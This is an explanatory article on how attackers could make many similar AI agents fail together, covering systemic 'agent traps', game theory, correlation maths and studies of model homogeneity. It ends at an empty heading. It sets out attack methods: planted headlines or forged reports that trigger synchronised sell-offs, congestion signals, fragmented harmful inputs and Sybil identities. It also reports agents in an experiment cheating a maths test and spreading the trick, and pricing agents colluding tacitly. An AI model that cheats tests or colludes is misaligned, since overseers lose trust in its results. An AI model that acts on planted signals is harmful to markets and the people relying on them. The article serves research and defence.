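# How attackers can make many similar AI agents fail together: congestion, cascades, tacit collusion and Sybil attacks

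## What does it mean for an attacker to make many AI agents fail together?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually run by a large language model, that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts with little human supervision. Agents search the web, answer email, make purchases and combine these tasks. Each acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Many agents share an underlying model, and many read the same prices, headlines and websites. An attacker who plants one message where many agents will see it may therefore make them all react in much the same way, in a market or network that cannot handle so many similar actions at once. The attacker does this without breaking into any system, and each agent's action is sensible on its own.

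It is still unclear how far this works in practice. The researchers who describe the danger most directly also call it more theoretical than attacks on single agents.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle, though such groups were still fairly rare. It also notes that software is easy to copy. A developer pays the vast cost of training a leading model once and can spread it over millions of running instances. Using copies of one model is therefore cheaper than training many different ones, so agents can end up alike without anyone planning it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of the economy forming, in which such agents transact and coordinate at scales and speeds beyond direct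 human oversight.

A systemic failure is a breakdown of a shared system, such as a market, a road network or a vote, that arises from how the agents' actions combine. It can happen even if no single agent malfunctions. The multi-agent risks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) include hazards that are absent when agents run alone, which makes them hard to test for. A developer can test one agent for months without finding a fault and still know very little about how ten thousand copies would affect a stock exchange.

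### A table at every restaurant

Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. Suppose the town has 50 restaurants with 20 tables each. One such assistant holds 50 of the 1,000 tables, or 5%, and hardly anyone notices. Twenty assistants hold every table, though their users will need only 20 of them, and nobody else can book dinner.

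Game theory is the study of situations like this one, in which rational players' choices combine into outcomes that none of them may have intended (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*). The made-up scores below illustrate the problem. Each score is how well the evening turns out for one assistant's user.

| | The others book one table each | The others book everywhere |
|---|---|---|
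| This assistant books one table | 8 | 0 |
| This assistant books everywhere | 10 | 3 |

Booking everywhere gives the user more in both columns, 10 instead of 8 and 3 instead of 0. So every assistant that serves its user well will book everywhere, and every user ends up with 3, although they would all have had 8 if every assistant had booked one table. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An assistant that went back to booking a single table while the others kept booking everywhere would drop its user from 3 to 0.

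A social dilemma is any situation like this one, in which selfish incentives work against the collective good. Littering and aggressive driving are other examples. The assistants in the example are doing exactly what their users would want. As Hammond and colleagues stress, making each agent faithful to its own principal does not help here, because the principals' interests conflict.

### The claim in *AI Agent Traps*

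The restaurant dilemma arose without an attacker. *AI Agent Traps*, which Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind posted on the Social Science Research Network in March 2026, presents a framework that partly covers what happens when someone sets up such a dilemma on purpose. It defines an agent trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect an AI agent that reads it. Four of its six classes of trap target a single agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions, and another targets the human who oversees the agent. The remaining class, systemic traps, targets the way many agents behave together.

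Systemic traps exploit the similarities between agents. Agents with similar reward functions (the scores that training pushes a model to maximise), training data or base architectures are likely to respond to the same stimulus in highly correlated ways. Some actions are harmless when one agent takes them but ruinous when all of them do so at once. An attacker who can shape what the agents see can therefore choose a stimulus that triggers such an action, without taking over any of them.

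Franklin and colleagues call this adversarial mechanism design. Mechanism design is the branch of economics in which someone writes the rules of, say, an auction so that self-interested bidders produce the result the designer wants. In the adversarial version, the attacker wants a bad result and mostly changes the information agents receive, not the rules. Franklin and colleagues write that the attacker structures the information landscape "to force agents into a destructive equilibrium". Defenders can also use information design, the deliberate choice of who learns what, which Hammond and colleagues list among the promising ways to reduce multi-agent risk.

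The word "equilibrium" fits some attacks much better than others. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Game Theory* defines a Nash equilibrium as one in which each player's action is the best one given that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. A planted headline about an empty road fails the second condition. Each agent that steers for the road is making the best choice given its beliefs, but it has misjudged how many others are on their way, and once they are all stuck there, each would rather be somewhere else. Better information can undo this shared mistake, although the damage may come first. High prices, by contrast, can be an equilibrium if every seller would lose by cutting its price alone, and they may then outlast the signal that started them.

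The framework has five kinds of systemic trap:

- In a congestion trap, the attacker broadcasts a signal that sends similar agents after the same limited resource at once.
- In an interdependence cascade, the attacker disturbs a fragile balance so that each agent's reaction becomes the next agent's signal, much as automated traders reacted to one another in the "Flash Crash" of 2010.
- In a tacit collusion trap, the attacker plants a public signal, such as a manipulated index of demand, that competing pricing agents can use as a cue to keep prices high without exchanging a message.
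- In a compositional fragment trap, the attacker splits a harmful input into harmless-looking pieces that do damage only when several agents put them together.
- In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities that appear to be independent and uses them to sway a group's decision.

Everything except the last two depends heavily on agents responding alike, which they may not do. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes a simulation by four European Central Bank economists of a run on a mutual fund, using two types of AI agent. Agents that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, tended to stay invested together or rush out together, and they tended to withdraw even when the state of the fund gave them no reason to. Agents that ran on language models formed different expectations about what the others would do, so they failed to coordinate and made partial withdrawals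 in a messy pattern. Sharing an environment was evidently not enough to make them act alike. A strong false signal might still do so, but that would need a separate experiment.

Franklin and colleagues class systemic traps, along with traps for human overseers, as "a more theoretical attack surface" that they expect to emerge as agent economies grow. They claim only some preliminary evidence for systemic traps and regard some of the attacks on single agents as better understood. They add that many of their categories lack standard benchmarks, so nobody knows how robust deployed agents are.

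Franklin went further than the paper in a post on X, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. He wrote that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. His post is consistent with the paper only on a generous reading of "proof of concept". For systemic traps, the paper cites game theory, simulations with learning algorithms and language models, the record of the Flash Crash, and false traffic data that misled human drivers. This evidence makes the mechanisms credible, but it includes no case of an attacker bringing down a live system full of language-model agents, so the paper's cautious wording is the better guide.

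### Failures sorted by what the agents are after

A year before *AI Agent Traps*, Hammond and 43 co-authors, including Franklin and Leibo, classified multi-agent failures differently. They distinguished three failure modes by whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed, and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to choose compatible actions. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in a small experiment with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. On the same simulated road, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, while models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The models are old and the experiment is tiny, but the logic doesn't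 depend on either. The two copies blocked the ambulance because they followed different conventions, and following the same one would have let it through. Whether homogeneity is dangerous therefore depends on the task. It helps when drivers must agree on a side of the road, but hurts when they need to spread out across several routes into town.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly than most people would. They mean any case where agents with differing goals reach an outcome that could be better for one of them without being worse for the others. The hoarded restaurant tables are one example. Another comes from GovSim, a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues (2024) in which language models share a fishing lake, a common pasture or a limit on pollution. They tested 15 models, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.

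Collusion is cooperation where nobody outside the group wants it. The standard setting is a market, in which buyers depend on sellers competing.

The two frameworks overlap only partly. Tacit collusion traps clearly belong under collusion, and congestion among agents with different owners is mostly conflict. Cascades don't fit any of the three failure modes well. In their table of case studies, Hammond and colleagues list the Flash Crash under two of their seven "risk factors" instead of a failure mode. Risk factors are conditions that can cause a failure largely regardless of the agents' goals. The two that apply here are network effects, where a small change in some agents or their connections transforms the behaviour of the whole group, and destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another produce feedback loops. Attacks come under another factor, multi-agent security. Homogeneity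 is only one entry under network effects, whereas *AI Agent Traps* gives it a much larger role, as the source of the attacker's leverage.

### With an attacker and without

Neither framework divides failures by who set them off, and the evidence is hard to weigh without doing that. There are three cases.

The first is failure with no attacker, caused by the agents' ordinary incentives and reactions, as with the restaurant tables. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which introduced the work of Hammond and colleagues in February 2025, stated that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Some have since appeared, at least in the laboratory. The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes an experiment, published by Google DeepMind researchers in September 2026, in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures with a shared message board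 and knowledge library. Within an hour, some of the agents had found a way to cheat the test, and the trick spread through the library and private messages. Other agents then began to audit the fraudulent proofs, warn their peers and stage boycotts. No outsider prompted the cheating or the response to it. The agents also behaved differently from one another, which again counts against the simple picture in which identical agents all fail together.

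An outsider can also trigger a failure by controlling something the agents read, without controlling any of the agents. Franklin and colleagues suggest that a crafted news headline could set off a synchronised sell-off among financial agents, or that a fabricated financial report could start a cascade. The attack takes little effort, since one message may be enough, but it works only if the agents see the message, believe it and respond in the same direction, and the system is fragile enough for their response to matter.

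In the third case, failure caused by agents the attacker controls, the attacker creates the correlation directly: a thousand fake accounts act together because one person runs them. The victims don't have to be very similar, as long as the system counts each identity as a separate participant. Franklin and colleagues cite attacks on navigation apps in which researchers used "ghost riders", vehicles that existed only as data, to report false traffic and steer real drivers into a chokepoint. Those drivers were people, so this kind of attack is older than AI agents. The example also shows that attackers can combine methods, because the false reports became a shared signal for everyone who relied on the app.

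The three cases differ in what would happen without the attacker. In the first, the failure would still happen. In the second, it would not start, or would need an accidental trigger. In the third, the group would decide using only the votes and reports of its real members. The three can look identical from the outside, since a price chart of a sell-off does not show whether the report that triggered it was honest, mistaken or forged.

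This affects what evidence can prove. An unintended crash shows that a system can break, and perhaps how, but not that an attacker could have picked the moment, predicted the agents' reaction or profited from it. The remedies differ too. Checking the source of a report can stop a forgery but does nothing about agents that hoard tables for their users. Proof that every account belongs to a different person does not protect against a false headline that misleads all of their agents.

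## How alike are today's AI agents, and how is likeness measured?

A planted headline can do damage only if many agents react to it in much the same way. Researchers' estimates of how alike AI systems are range from almost identical to hardly alike at all, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure likeness.

Concern about many decision-makers relying on one algorithm predates language-model agents. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) developed a theory of this situation, known as algorithmic monoculture. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin every field if they all hold the same crop. The paper showed that even a good shared algorithm can hurt in normal times. Most people had assumed that it would help then and hurt only when something unexpected happened.

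In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the first firm hires the top candidate on the shared list and the second gets the runner-up. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it often prefers someone other than the person already hired. It then gets its own first choice, who is on average a better hire than a runner-up. Under fairly mild conditions, there is an algorithm accurate enough that each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had used it. This is the same kind of trap as the restaurant bookings, except that here the loss comes from the likeness between the firms' rankings.

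*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) also looked for shared failures, this time in commercial products. Suppose three speech recognisers each fail 10% of users. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail the same user one time in a thousand. If they fail on the same accents, it could be one time in ten, and no product's own error rate would show the difference. Toups and colleagues tested three image, three speech and three text systems on eleven datasets. In every setting, the systems all failed together, and all succeeded together, more often than unrelated systems would.

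### What correlation does to a crowd

Suppose N agents each decide how many shares to buy or sell. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's order, meaning the average squared distance between the order and its usual level. Let ρ be the pairwise correlation, which is 0 if two agents' orders have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they always move together. The covariance of any two orders is then ρσ². To get the variance of the total, add the N variances and one covariance for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs:

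Var(total) = Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²

Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order:

Var(average) = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, because the agents' individual differences cancel out. The second term doesn't contain N, so adding agents doesn't change it.

N independent agents would have an average with variance σ²/N. The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the real one. Setting σ²/n equal to the variance above and solving for n gives:

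n = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

With 400 agents and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 400/200.5, or about 2. As N grows, it approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Pairwise correlation | 10 agents count as | 400 agents count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 400 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, reduces 400 agents to fewer than 10.

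Markets are affected by the total of all agents' orders, not the average. If each agent's order typically strays 100 shares from its usual level, 400 independent agents produce a typical imbalance of about 2,000 shares between buying and selling. If the correlation between agents' orders is ρ = 0.5, the imbalance is about 28,000 shares, even though each agent's orders vary no more than before.

The formula can understate the risk from attackers, because researchers estimate ρ by averaging over whatever inputs they happen to test. Agents that disagree about most headlines may still all overreact to the same one, and an attacker would look for that headline.

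### Four sources of likeness

Agents can be alike because they run the same model, their models learned from similar data in similar ways, they come from the same product with the same instructions, or they read the same feed. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) separate some of these causes in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They remove an agent's sensible response to mispricing, then split the rest of its behaviour into a part it shares with its model family, a part all agents share because of their common environment, and a part of its own.

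Suppose the family accounts for 30% of the variance, the environment for 20% and the agent itself for 50%. Two agents from one family then correlate at 0.5, and two from different families at 0.2. A huge crowd from one family counts as about 2 independent agents. If every agent came from a different family, the crowd would still count as only about 5, because the agents would share an environment. The split also assumes that different families share only the environment, which overstates their independence, since their makers train them on much of the same internet data.

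The effect of sharing a model is clearest in Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a particular answer is right, and the price serves as the crowd's forecast. Begin and colleagues filled one with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and gave it questions with one right and one wrong answer. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, so the ten forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of agents rose from 5 to 40, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent.

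In a comparison of four families of small models, copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for pairs of different models. The figure for copies ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral.

Part of this likeness comes from preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model learns to favour the kind of answer that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues measured versions of one open model, Tulu 3, before and after that stage. Correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. This is good evidence that preference optimisation caused the increase, since it was the difference between the versions measured. That is a slight problem, because the same stage also makes models more helpful.

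Instructions also affect how alike agents are. When Begin and colleagues gave each of ten copies its own role, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Real products are often built in ways that make agents more alike. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, observe that builders of trading agents copy a few published designs, which share models and news feeds. The brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI trading agents by September 2026, but nobody has published how many run on the same model and instructions.

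The evidence on shared feeds is mixed. *Fin-Bias* (2026), a test of models that rate stocks from analysts' reports, found that the models diverged less when the reports included the analyst's own rating. When a random false rating was substituted, the models' average "herding score" was still about 30%. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports large differences between the forecasts of models that received identical market data and news. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, from the same family, disagreed more than almost any other pair, while the GPT-5 variants stayed close together. A common feed gives an attacker a way to reach many agents, but it evidently doesn't ensure that they draw the same conclusion.

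Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* that agents can also grow more alike by exchanging messages. The likeness measured here exists before they exchange any.

### Mistakes in common

Two good models will agree often simply because both are right. Most researchers therefore look at the mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions with three wrong options each, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On a harder set, mostly with ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

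Kim and colleagues also asked which pairs of models were most alike. On the harder set, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement rate, and sharing an underlying architecture added about 8. More accurate models shared more errors even after adjusting for both factors. A Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although nobody has announced a connection between them.

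When models share errors, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though at least one model was right.

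Forecasts of real events also give a high correlation between models, but it probably greatly overstates how alike the forecasts are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like one oracle with some noise. But the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If three forecasters answered roughly 50% to every question, with small, independent random variations, their errors would correlate almost perfectly, because nearly all of each error would come from the outcome they share.

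### Alike compared with what?

Much of this research has the same problem. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that calling models "too alike" is meaningless without specifying how alike independent models would be. Two of them had helped make the case that monoculture is a concern. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theory, and Garg helped compare 350 models.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose two models answer 100 questions. Half are easy, and both models always get them right. On the hard half, each model is right 40% of the time, independently of the other. Each scores 70% overall. Based on those scores alone, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of questions. Instead, they are on 76%, and their errors correlate at 0.43. That is close to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured between different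 models, but here the correlation comes entirely from some questions being harder than others.

Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline and reran earlier comparisons. Much of the apparent likeness disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But this adjustment may also hide real likeness. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their design and data, those models looked unrelated too. The likeness came back once they added other companies' models. If every model in a sample has the same weakness, the questions that expose it will simply look hard. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell whether shared weaknesses or hard questions explain the agreement among commercial models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

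*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses a stricter baseline than most and still finds some likeness. For each pair among 38 models, Tieman and Markou (2026) used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, so that a trick question would not make two models look related. They also compared the models' writing by compressing it, since texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least. These averages are well above zero but far below the headline numbers. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so differences in question difficulty may account for some of the remaining likeness.

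Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to replace half of a group's agents with another company's needs the figure adjusted for question difficulty, because the hard questions will be hard for the new agents too. The raw figure is more relevant to an attacker. If a certain kind of forged report is hard for every model to spot, the attacker can choose that kind, and most of the agents will fall for it together. The harm is the same whether the shared failure is classed as monoculture or difficulty.

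*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both independent and shared error by collecting repeated rough numerical estimates from fifteen small models. After the researchers subtracted a model's average answer to each question, the correlations between its separate answers were only −0.01 to 0.03, so copies of a model varied independently around a common wrong value. Different models also tended to be wrong in the same direction. Their average errors correlated at 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging more answers from one model reduces the independent variation but not the shared error, as the variance formula predicts.

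### Trading decisions

Ross and colleagues tested models on a task closer to real trading than exam questions are. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between the share price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. For each model, they fitted a line that predicted its order from the price gap, then kept only what the line did not explain. They call this remainder non-corrective behaviour because it is not part of pushing the price back to its true value. It is not necessarily a mistake, since a reasonable trader might also respond to a trend or to an analyst.

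Across the 21 pairs formed by the seven models, the remainders moved together more closely when the two models were more capable. This held whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by users' votes in chatbot comparisons (t = 3.94) or by MMLU-Pro, a broad exam (t = 4.88). Sharing a provider made no significant difference (p = 0.39 and 0.28). However many models they combined, the variance of the average remainder could not fall below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. Dividing 0.010 by 0.021 gives a correlation of roughly 0.48, so by the formula above even an unlimited number of such models would count as about two independent ones.

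The data from Ross and colleagues can't support their conclusion that buying models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure. They list eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and any seven of those contain only three pairs from the same company. A real effect of provider could easily go unnoticed in three pairs. Kim and colleagues, who studied hundreds of models, did find a modest effect.

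The link with capability is more believable, because Kim and colleagues also found it in a different task. But the 21 pairs are not independent, since each model appears in six of them. One unusual model can therefore shift the whole result, and ordinary significance tests overstate the strength of the finding. Tieman and Markou deal with this by resampling whole models instead of pairs. Several of Ross and colleagues' models were also small, such as Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-5 nano. They also averaged five answers per scenario before comparing models, which removes some of the random variation that single agents would show in a real market. This makes the models look more alike than individual agents would be.

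### Agents with a reason to differ

None of these tests gave the models a reason to take account of one another's choices, as a crowded market or road would. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes primary monoculture, the likeness agents show by default, from strategic monoculture, the likeness they adopt or avoid in response to incentives.

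In one experiment, 16 language models and 301 people named things such as a city, a colour or a month. One group only had to give a valid answer, another had to match an unseen partner's answer, and a third had to give a different answer from an unseen partner's. The table shows how often two randomly chosen players gave the same answer.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
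|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything valid | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models were far more alike than people by default, but they adjusted when the task changed. They said "1" about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, and 79% of the time when they had to match a partner. They also gave more varied answers when rewarded for differing, though they were much less successful at this than people. Copies of a model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, on average across all topics. By comparison, two players picking letters of the alphabet at random would match 4% of the time (1 in 26).

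Models varied widely in how often their copies gave the same answer when instructed to differ: 93% of the time for Gemma 3 27B, a small Google model, and 11% for DeepSeek-R1. Models that reason step by step before answering were generally better at differing. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the outcome. This makes sense, because two copies that think of the same way to differ will still give the same answer.

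These results suggest that a single value of ρ for "AI agents" would be misleading. The models agree 58% of the time by default but half as often when they have a reason to differ, so a quiz probably overstates how alike they would be when they have information that crowding harms them. An attacker would do best with a signal that hides the crowding, so that the agents get no cue to spread out. Still, naming cities is a very simple task, and the models could not learn because they had no memory of their earlier answers. Newer models may also do better, since Ballestero and colleagues collected the answers in November 2025.

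### When likeness does no harm

AI models often agree because they are right. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same kind of job. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them by lottery. But if every firm had ranked applicants perfectly, all 20 would have interviewed the same quarter, and 75% of applicants would have got no interview. The exclusion rate alone therefore can't show whether the models share a bias or are ranking applicants correctly.

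A loss from monoculture also doesn't have to be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss in a hiring market where employers receive common advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. This is compatible with Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof that a loss can occur. But hiring is an easy test case, because one firm's bad hire doesn't immediately trigger firings at every other firm.

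The variance formula leads to the same conclusion, because the floor is ρσ² and not ρ alone. Agents with a correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01 have a floor of 0.009. A more diverse group with a correlation of 0.2 but a variance of 0.1 has a floor of 0.02, more than twice as high. If better models agree more but each varies less, a group of them could be safer than a diverse group of worse ones. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, but their regressions show only that the correlation rises with capability, not that the floor does. In their simulated market, AI traders moved the price closer to its true value when they had sound information and away from it when they all read the same misleading commentary.

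## How does one shared signal send agents to the same scarce resource?

Similarity among agents does the most direct harm when many of them want the same scarce resource. Congestion occurs when too many agents choose a limited resource at once, such as a charging station, a fast road or a cheap server, and demand exceeds its capacity. Each agent's best choice therefore depends on what the others choose, and agents that reason alike will struggle to choose differently.

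### Games about crowding

The economist Robert Rosenthal defined congestion games in 1973. Each player picks from a set of resources, such as roads, and the penalty for using a resource depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal proved that every such game has a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises.

His proof also gives a way to reach one. For each road, add the travel time with one driver on it, with two drivers, and so on up to the current number, then add the results for all the roads. When one driver switches, this total changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time. If drivers switch one at a time, and only to save time, every switch lowers the total. The drivers can be arranged in only a finite number of ways, so the total must eventually stop falling, and then no driver can save time by switching.

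Switching to the quicker road works only if drivers take turns. Suppose 29 of 50 drivers are on the slower of two roads, and each notices that the other is quicker. Traffic improves if one of them switches, but if all 29 switch at the same moment, all 50 drivers end up on the same road.

W. Brian Arthur gave the problem its best-known form in 1994, with the El Farol bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people want to go on the same night, but the bar is pleasant only if no more than about 60 turn up. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because they all go if they expect a quiet night and all stay home if they expect a crowd. In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this into the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win.

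Mori and Johnson (2026) point out in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that identical agents in these games can safely share a random rule if each makes its own independent draw. If each of 100 agents goes to the bar with a probability of 50%, the bar will usually have between 40 and 60 guests. But if they all apply the same fixed reasoning to the same attendance figures, either everyone goes or nobody does.

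### A hundred agents and sixty places

Suppose 100 agents each request a place on a server with probability 0.5, and the server can handle 60 requests. The average number of requests is 50. If the agents choose independently, the standard deviation is 5, so an overload is more than two standard deviations above the average and has about a 2% chance of happening.

Now suppose the pairwise correlation is 0.2. By the variance formula given earlier, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, and the standard deviation rises to about 23. Sixty requests is now less than half a standard deviation above average, so the chance of an overload is about one third, even though no agent requests a place more often than before.

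| Each agent's probability | Correlation | Average requests | Chance of overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 | about 33% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.65, after a broadcast | 0 | 65 | 83% |
| 0.7, after a broadcast | 0 | 70 | 98% |
| 0.7, after a broadcast | 0.2 | 70 | about 70% |

A broadcast such as "the server is free" works differently, because it raises every agent's probability of choosing the server. If that probability goes from 0.5 to 0.7, an overload is almost certain even if the agents still choose independently. Correlation then makes an overload less likely, because it spreads the total more widely around 70, so the total falls below 60 more often. But it also makes the worst overloads larger.

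An attacker therefore only needs most of the agents to favor the same option when they read the message.

A shared signal can make agents' choices correlate. Suppose it sets every agent's probability of using the server at 72% on half of all days and 28% on the other half. Over many days, the agents' choices correlate at 0.2, and the server overloads on about half the days. The table, which assumes a bell-shaped spread, gives only one third. An attacker who controls the signal can choose on which days the probability is 72%.

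### Language models at the bar

Mori and Johnson had language models play a version of the El Farol game in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents per run. Agents saw recent attendance and chose whether to request one unit of a resource. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit when there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it stayed away when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point.

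With four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Four agents flipping fair coins would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson conclude that more capable agents can make collective failure more likely.

That conclusion needs qualifying because the groups were tiny and most of the models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, are now old. The runs also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may explain part of the gap, and they give no confidence intervals for the gap.

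The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. Four agents overload two units only if at least three make a request. If that happened in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from the large-model runs in a cluster whose average is only 21%.

The coin-flip baseline is also demanding because it suits a different goal from the one the agents were given, which was to maximise their own score. If four selfish players all request the resource with the same probability, that probability must be about 65% for none of them to gain by deviating, and they then overload the resource in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it slightly less often than that, so their overloads could come from ordinary selfish play, without the agents being unusually alike.

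The runs in which all three agents had the same personality support the point about leaning the same way. With one unit available, three "optimists" overloaded it in 89% of rounds, three "trend-followers" in 81% and three cautious agents in 25%. The optimists' choices hardly correlated from round to round, but frequent overload didn't require correlation, because three independent agents that each make a request 80% of the time would overload the resource in 90% of rounds.

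### Does diversity make scarcity worse?

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) concludes that diversity among models increases overload when resources are scarce. This appears to contradict the idea that homogeneity is the danger.

The study used seven agents running very small models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, such as might fit on a cheap device. In each round, a model read the recent levels of demand as a string of digits and predicted the next one. A separate program turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. Each agent also had a disposition, a number that set how far it followed its model's forecast or did the opposite. Johnson then compared five kinds of group:

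- agents that flip independent coins, with the probability set to match capacity
- identical models that adjust their dispositions as they learn
- different models that don't learn
- different models that learn
- different models that learn and also form "tribes" with agents of similar disposition

With room for three or fewer of the seven agents, the coin-flippers caused the fewest overloads and the identical learners caused the most. With room for four or more, the two groups of diverse learners did best, and their overloads fell to almost zero when capacity was plentiful. The ranking changed where capacity was about half the number of agents.

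Johnson explains the crossing by the size of the blocs that act together. In the most elaborate version, agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three, with one agent left over. A tribe of three is too big for a resource with room for two, but it fits one with room for four. Forming tribes reduced overload when capacity was scarce because it limits how much demand can swing. Blocs of three, three and one contribute 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 to the variance of demand, compared with 7² = 49 if all seven agents move together. Johnson's code sorted the agents into tribes, so the tribes didn't emerge from the models.

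The "identical" group that did best consisted of independent coin-flippers, so the result does not show that identical language models are safer. Someone also had to know both the capacity and the number of agents to set the coins correctly. When Johnson compared groups that learned, identical models did worse than diverse ones under scarcity. His advice that seven electric cars sharing two chargers should run "identical cheap firmware" makes sense only if the firmware has each car choose at random, independently of the others.

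### One sentence in a traffic report

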